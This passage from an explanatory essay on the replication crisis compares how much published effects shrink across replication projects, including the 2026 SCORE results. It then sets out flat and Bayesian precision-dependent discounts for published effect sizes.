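| *Nature* and *Science*, first stage | 54%, 57% | 0.53, 0.44 | 84% |
| Psychology, 73 of the 100 studies | 55%, 35% | 0.64, 0.37 | 57% |

The last column shows the predicted fall divided by the observed fall. Psychology's figure of 0.37 is lower than the 0.49 usually quoted because it is the average of the individual studies' ratios rather than one mean divided by another.

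In economics and in the *Nature* and *Science* project, a model of selection alone predicts nearly all of the shrinkage. The predictions are imprecise, with standard errors of 12 and 13 percentage points for the replication rates, so moderate p-hacking or heterogeneity could go undetected in both. For psychology, the standard error is only 5 points, and the model clearly predicts too little shrinkage. Something else reduced effects by roughly another quarter of their original size. Vu's candidate explanations include p-hacking, heterogeneity, measurement error, and differences between subfields and between simple effects and interactions. After Many Labs 5, faulty protocols look like a less likely explanation than they did in 2016.

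Vu's model also shows why success rates should fall short of their targets even without bias. Suppose the true effect is 2.5 standard errors and the replicators aim for 90% power to detect the original estimate. If the original study overestimates the effect by one standard error, the replication will be too small and have only 64% power. If the original underestimates it by the same amount, the replication will be nearly five times as large as the original and have more than 99% power. The overestimate lowers power by 26 points and the underestimate raises it by less than 10, so average power is below 90% even when the errors cancel out. The shortfall is largest when the original studies had low power. An original study with 33% power has only about a 50% chance of replicating under this rule, even with no p-hacking, no publication bias and an exact copy of the procedure.

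A success rate of 60% against a target of 92% is weak evidence of misconduct or bad methods, but it does suggest that the original studies had low statistical power.

### False positives or inflated effects

An average shrinkage of half could mean that every effect is half as large as reported, or that half of the effects do not exist. A reader deciding whether to rely on a particular finding needs to know which is closer to the truth.

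The *Nature* and *Science* project was better able than earlier ones to show whether all effects shrink by a similar amount, because its samples were larger. If all 21 effects had been half their published size, the second stage would have detected at least 90% of them, or about 19, but only 13 replicated. Ebersole and colleagues recount that the successful replications averaged 75% of the original effect size and the unsuccessful ones averaged close to zero, which looks more like two groups of effects than one.

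Camerer and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model in which each original finding is either a false positive or a real effect that the original study may have exaggerated. They estimated that 67% of the findings were real effects, and that these averaged 71% of their original size. Multiplying the two gives an expected relative effect size of 0.48, close to the 0.46 observed in the replications. On these estimates, false positives account for about 33 of the 52 percentage points of shrinkage, and exaggeration of real effects for the other 19. The split is rough because there were only 21 studies, and no study of this size can distinguish a zero effect from a very small one.

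Using the 75% from the successful replications instead of the model would understate the inflation in real effects, because a replication counts as successful only if it is significant, and selecting for significance also inflated the original results. If we suppose again that every effect in the 2015 project was exactly half its published size, the replications that reached significance would average 79% of the original effect, and a reader would conclude that real effects shrink by a fifth when they shrink by half. High power made this bias much smaller in the *Nature* and *Science* project, but the average still leaves out any real effect too small for the replications to detect.

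Selection and false positives are compatible explanations. In Vu's fitted model for the *Nature* and *Science* studies, nearly four-fifths of all the effects that researchers test, published or not, are smaller than a tenth of the typical standard error, which is practically zero. This estimate is very uncertain, but it shows that a model can explain the shrinkage with selection alone and still imply that many of the published findings are false.

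In *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology*, Almudevar and Almudevar (2026) object that the Open Science Collaboration's benchmark of 89 successes does not allow for the false positives that honest research also produces. In their model, replications with 90% power would succeed roughly 45% of the time in an exploratory field where only 5% of the hypotheses are true. They also argue that the collaboration's method is enough to explain why its success rate was lower than those of other projects. That is hard to accept, because the economics project planned its samples by the same rule and reported the same average power, yet had a success rate of 61%.

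### When many published studies agree

Noise in single studies does not seem to be the only problem, because replications also find smaller effects than meta-analyses, which pool the published studies on a question. In *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020) examined 15 effects that had both a meta-analysis and a large replication across several laboratories. The meta-analyses gave effects almost three times as large on average, and the two estimates differed significantly in 12 of the 15 cases. Three standard methods of correcting a meta-analysis for bias did little to close the gap.

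Pooling studies reduces noise but keeps any bias they share, so publication bias is an obvious possible explanation. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, reanalysed the same 15 pairs and concluded that the gap remains unexplained. A meta-analysis often covers many versions of a procedure and many kinds of participants, while the replication project repeats one version, sometimes one poorly suited to showing the effect. Some of the threefold difference may therefore come from heterogeneity that direct replications, with their nearly identical protocols, are not designed to detect. The comparison is a good reason to distrust a pooled estimate from published studies, but it doesn't directly measure the winner's curse.

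In a cleaner test, laboratories would commit before publication to replicating their new findings whatever the results. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko et al., 2023) reported such a test, in which effects in the replications were 97% as large as the original ones. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024 over concerns that included the lack of preregistration for the analyses behind its main claim, so the 97% figure is not reliable evidence of how little effects shrink under good practice.

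## Discounting a published effect after the 2026 SCORE results

The earlier systematic projects drew on a few journals in psychology, economics and general science. In April 2026, SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a project with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA, reported on a much wider range. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, describe replications of 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The median replication had 99.6% power to detect the original effect.

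About half of the papers replicated (49.3%, counting each paper once no matter how many of its claims the project tested). Another 9.7% produced a significant result in the opposite direction. Even if every original effect were zero, chance would produce such a result only about 2.5% of the time, so some replications must have differed from the original studies by more than sampling noise.

The median r fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Tyner and colleagues report this as a 58% reduction in r and an 82% reduction in shared variance, which is r², the proportion of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. Before rounding, the replication r was 41.9% of the original, so shared variance fell to 0.419², or 17.6%, of its original value. The paper's abstract gives only the 82%, which makes SCORE look worse than earlier projects that reported r. In the 2015 psychology project, r roughly halved,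 which is a fall of about 76% in shared variance. The 58% is the right figure for discounting a correlation or a Cohen's d, because d is roughly proportional to r when effects are small.

### Disciplines and types of data

The last column of this table follows from the two medians.

| Discipline | Papers | Replicated | Median original r | Median replication r | Fall in r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
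| Business | 36 | 47% | 0.24 | 0.10 | 58% |
| Economics | 24 | 43% | 0.28 | 0.13 | 54% |
| Education | 13 | 63% | 0.15 | 0.11 | 27% |
| Political science | 15 | 52% | 0.16 | 0.05 | 69% |
| Psychology | 58 | 49% | 0.29 | 0.11 | 62% |
| Sociology | 18 | 51% | 0.10 | 0.03 | 70% |

Chance alone could easily produce the differences in success rate between disciplines (p = 0.76), and education, which had the highest rate, had only 13 papers. These results are too imprecise to justify a separate discount for each discipline.

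The type of data made a clearer difference. When teams collected new data, the median r fell from 0.28 to 0.11, or about 61%. When they used existing data that the original researchers had not used, it fell from 0.13 to 0.10, or about 23%. The replications found effects of nearly the same size in both groups, so the gap comes mostly from the original estimates. Sample size is a likely reason, because an r of 0.28 is significant with about 50 people, while an r of 0.13 needs about 230, and significant estimates from larger samples tend to be less inflated. The two groups still had similar success rates, 48% with new data and 51% with existing data. Tyner and colleagues suggest this may be because the replications with existing data had less power.

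They also replicated only positive results, so they expected some regression to the mean. To see how much selection this added, they extracted all the relevant results from 200 papers and found that 90% were significant. Leaving out the other 10% can't have changed much. Most of the selection had already happened before publication.

Feasibility may have mattered more. Tyner and colleagues chose papers at random until 1,500 were eligible, but research teams then picked the ones they had the skills and money to repeat. They finished 164, and psychology's share rose from 25% of the eligible papers to 35% of the completed ones. Expensive studies could be more or less replicable than the cheaper ones teams preferred. Teams could also update a procedure if they thought this would test the claim better, so changed conditions may explain part of the fall in effect size.

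### Strong and weak results

An average fall of 58% hides large differences between studies, as the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argues in *Heterogeneity in the Replicability of Psychological and Social Sciences*, a 2026 post on the blog Replication Index. He combined 222 significant original results from SCORE and the 2015 psychology project and analysed their z-values (estimates divided by their standard errors) with z-curve, a method he helped to develop. Z-curve estimates how much selection inflated the significant results, and uses that to estimate how often exact replications with the same sample sizes should succeed. It predicted that 68% would succeed, but only 42% of the actual replications did, although many had larger samples than the originals. Schimmack concludes that the true effects were smaller in the replications, and that regression to the mean explains only part of the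 fall.

The predicted success rate rose from 54% for barely significant results to over 90% for z-values above 5. Almost all of the 36 results with z-values above 6 should therefore have replicated, but nine failed. Schimmack had two language models rate how closely each of these replications matched its original. Of the 24 close replications, 21 succeeded, compared with 6 of the 12 looser ones. One of the close replications that failed concerned plumbing firms with names chosen to come first in the Yellow Pages. By 2020, when the study was replicated, customers were searching on Google instead. The numbers are small, and Schimmack looked for explanations after seeing the failures, but the results suggest that a very strong effect needs little discount if conditions have not changed.

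Schimmack also estimates that at most 6% of the original results were false positives, though his confidence interval allows up to 26%. This estimate is less secure because it depends on how many studies, including unpublished ones, reached significance. In *concerns about the z curve method* (2026), the statistician Erik van Zwet objects that estimates of that number based only on significant results are very unstable. His *Once more about the z-curve method* (2026) adds that small, practically undetectable errors in the method's assumptions can greatly change the answer. Replication Index's *Concerns About Z-Curve* (2026) replies that these objections do not affect the predicted replication rate.

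### Why one study establishes little

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *The Replication Crisis* (2013) that a single study typically establishes little, and that scientific findings earn trust when independent researchers obtain them again with new data and new procedures. Large samples and preregistration are not enough, in Gwern's view, because they reduce random error but not systematic error. One of the essay's examples is the *Literary Digest* poll before the 1936 US presidential election, which had a tiny sampling error because more than 2 million voters returned ballots. The poll predicted that Alf Landon would win 54.5% of the vote, but he won 36.7%. The magazine had taken its addresses from lists of telephone and car owners. Averaging many polls of the same kind would have reduced the random error further without correcting the systematic error.

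An original study and its replication can agree closely and both be wrong if they fail to account for the same outside influence. The smaller shrinkage in SCORE's studies that used existing data is therefore not evidence that their conclusions about causes are sounder.

In *Regression To The Mean Fallacies*, Gwern predicts that published effects will shrink with further replication and better methods, because p-hacking and similar biases select the most extreme results. In genetics, this decline can be calculated. Associations from genome-wide studies have to pass a very strict threshold, which inflates their estimated effects, and Gwern notes that they replicate about as often as statistical power and regression to the mean imply.

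### A flat discount

The economist Aaron Edlin wanted a rule of thumb he could apply on the spot, and asked Gelman how to read a study of 129 Jamaican children, which estimated that an early-childhood programme had raised their incomes as young adults by 42%. In *“Edlin’s rule” for routinely scaling down published estimates* (2014), Gelman wrote that halving every published estimate would bring readers much closer to the truth than taking them at face value.

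But he didn't think one factor could work for every study. For the Jamaican programme he guessed a factor between 1/5 and 1/2, which would make the gain 8% to 21%. For a claim that beautiful parents were 36% more likely to have girls, he suggested something like 1/100. For patterns that turn up year after year, such as the correlation between income and voting, he would use a factor close to 1. Edlin complained that a Bayesian should be willing to name a number.

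SCORE now supplies a discount factor of 0.42, which turns a published d of 0.50 into 0.21. The three earlier systematic projects would give factors between 0.46 and 0.66. Many researchers may already apply a similar discount. In *How failed replications change our effect size estimates*, Said (2014) informally asked researchers about a study that reported a d of 0.5, and most thought the true effect was closer to 0.2.

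A flat discount is easy to use and probably better than none, but it cuts an estimate from a study of 100 people by the same proportion as one from a study of 10,000.

### A discount that depends on precision

A Bayesian discount starts with a prior, which describes how large true effects tend to be before the reader sees the new result. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, use a normal curve centred on zero, so that small effects are common, large ones are rare, and both directions are equally likely. The best estimate of the true effect is then

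published estimate × prior variance / (prior variance + squared standard error)

Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 0.20, so that about 95% of true effects lie between −0.4 and 0.4. If d is 0.50 in the nap experiment, which has a standard error of 0.20, the discounted estimate is 0.50 × 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.25. If the standard error were 0.05, which takes about 1,600 people, the discounted estimate would be 0.50 × 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0025) = 0.47.

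The prior matters much more for the small study than for the large one:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Discounted d, standard error 0.20 | Discounted d, standard error 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

Gelman, Krefman and colleagues recommend choosing a realistic prior by first thinking about how the effect varies from person to person (*Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, 2026). If naps improve memory by 0.4 standard deviations in a quarter of people and do nothing for the rest, the average effect is only 0.1.

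Researchers can also estimate a prior from many past studies. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) did this in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, using 23,747 randomised trials from the Cochrane database of medical reviews. They estimated a median power of 13%. Their prior combines four normal curves, all centred on zero but with different widths, so the discount depends on the strength of the result as well as its precision. A strong result probably comes from one of the wider curves, where large effects are common, so it needs less correction. By their figures, the discount is about 37% for a result 1.96 standard errors from zero, 27% at 3 and 14% at 5. With a single normal curve, the percentage would be the same for all three if their standard errors were equal.

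The right prior also depends on the kind of study. In *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error of estimates* (2020), van Zwet and Gelman looked at 178 late-stage (phase 3) trials that compared a treatment with a placebo. Such trials usually go ahead only after earlier tests have looked promising. A barely significant result in these trials needed a discount of only 13%.

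A large sample justifies a small discount only if the reader also trusts the study's method. The formula can account for doubts about the method by including Gwern's systematic error. Suppose the large study's method could be off by about 0.20 in either direction, whatever its sample size. Adding 0.20² to the squared standard error lowers the discounted estimate from 0.47 to 0.24, about the same as for the small study.

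### Publication bias and p-hacking

Publication bias alone does not make the formula wrong, so readers don't need to discount further just because journals reject insignificant results. Those rejections change how many results of each size readers see, but not the average true effect behind results of a given size. Imagine 1,000 studies that all report a d of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.20, and whose true effects average 0.25. If journals reject every study with an estimate of 0.30, these 1,000 are unaffected. If journals also reject half of the 1,000 without knowing the true effects, the true effects of the remaining 500 still average 0.25.

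This works only if the prior describes all the studies that researchers run, including unpublished ones. A prior based on published estimates will be too wide, which makes the discount too small. In the comments on Gelman's post, gwern proposed building priors from all the meta-analyses in a field, and treated the result as an upper bound because researchers seldom replicate weak effects often enough to pool them. Correcting the meta-analyses for bias first may not help much. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) points out that standard corrections have to estimate how severe the bias is from the same studies they are correcting, which are often few. In *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025) instead model publication bias while estimating a prior from 326,060 results in medical abstracts.

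P-hacking is a different problem because it changes the reported estimate itself. If an honest analysis of the nap experiment gave a d of 0.30 and the researcher pushed it to 0.50, the formula would give 0.25 instead of the correct 0.15. A smaller adjustment, such as moving a p-value from 0.06 to 0.049, raises the estimate in this experiment by only about 0.02.

P-hacking can reduce the average bias in a literature as well as increase it. Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, show that rerunning a study until the result is significant always makes the average published estimate more biased. Small adjustments to an analysis can reduce the average bias when journals strongly favour significant results, because they add estimates that only just pass the threshold. Cai and colleagues estimate that p-hacking may have offset as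 much as 54% of the bias from selective publication in research on behavioural nudges, but that it increased the bias by 27% in research on development aid and growth. There is therefore no standard extra discount for p-hacking.

### Testing the predictions

Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, tested this kind of reasoning against real replications. Their priors were Vu's earlier estimates of the true effects in three fields, corrected for publication bias. They calculated predictive power, the probability that a replication of the same size will be significant in the same direction, given the original p-value. For a result with a p-value of 0.05, this probability would be 50% if the original estimate of the effect were exactly right. Vu and Faridani put it at 25% in experimental economics, 22% in psychology and 10% for the social science experiments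 in *Nature* and *Science*. Even at a p-value of 0.01, it was 40%, 37% and 23%, respectively.

These figures are well below the 54% that z-curve predicts for barely significant results. The lower estimates fit the 2015 psychology project better, since results close to the significance threshold rarely replicated in that project.

Vu and Faridani adjusted their predictions to the replications' actual sample sizes and compared them with the outcomes of 70 studies. Researchers had also bet on these studies in prediction markets. Vu and Faridani's average predictions closely matched the observed success rates, while the markets were too optimistic. The average squared error was 0.216 for the model and 0.220 for the markets, so a formula that used only the original test statistics did about as well as experts who could read the papers.

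Both scores are only modestly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always predicting 50%. The model did best in economics (0.188) and barely beat that baseline in psychology (0.243). Vu and Faridani argue that p-hacking and changed conditions aren't needed to explain low replication rates. Their argument is more convincing for economics than for psychology, where Vu's earlier predictions from the same estimates were too high. Schimmack, whose analysis includes many of the same psychology studies, also found more failures than selection could explain. A discount from this model is therefore probably too small for psychology.

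The same calculations show how much one replication should change a reader's judgement. In experimental economics, an original result with a p-value of 0.05 has a 16% chance of reflecting an effect close to zero (defined by Vu and Faridani as less than about a third of a standard error). A successful replication of the same size lowers that chance to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%, because such a small replication would often miss a real effect too. For the *Nature* and *Science* experiments, the chance is 76% before replication, 21% after a success and 82% after a failure.
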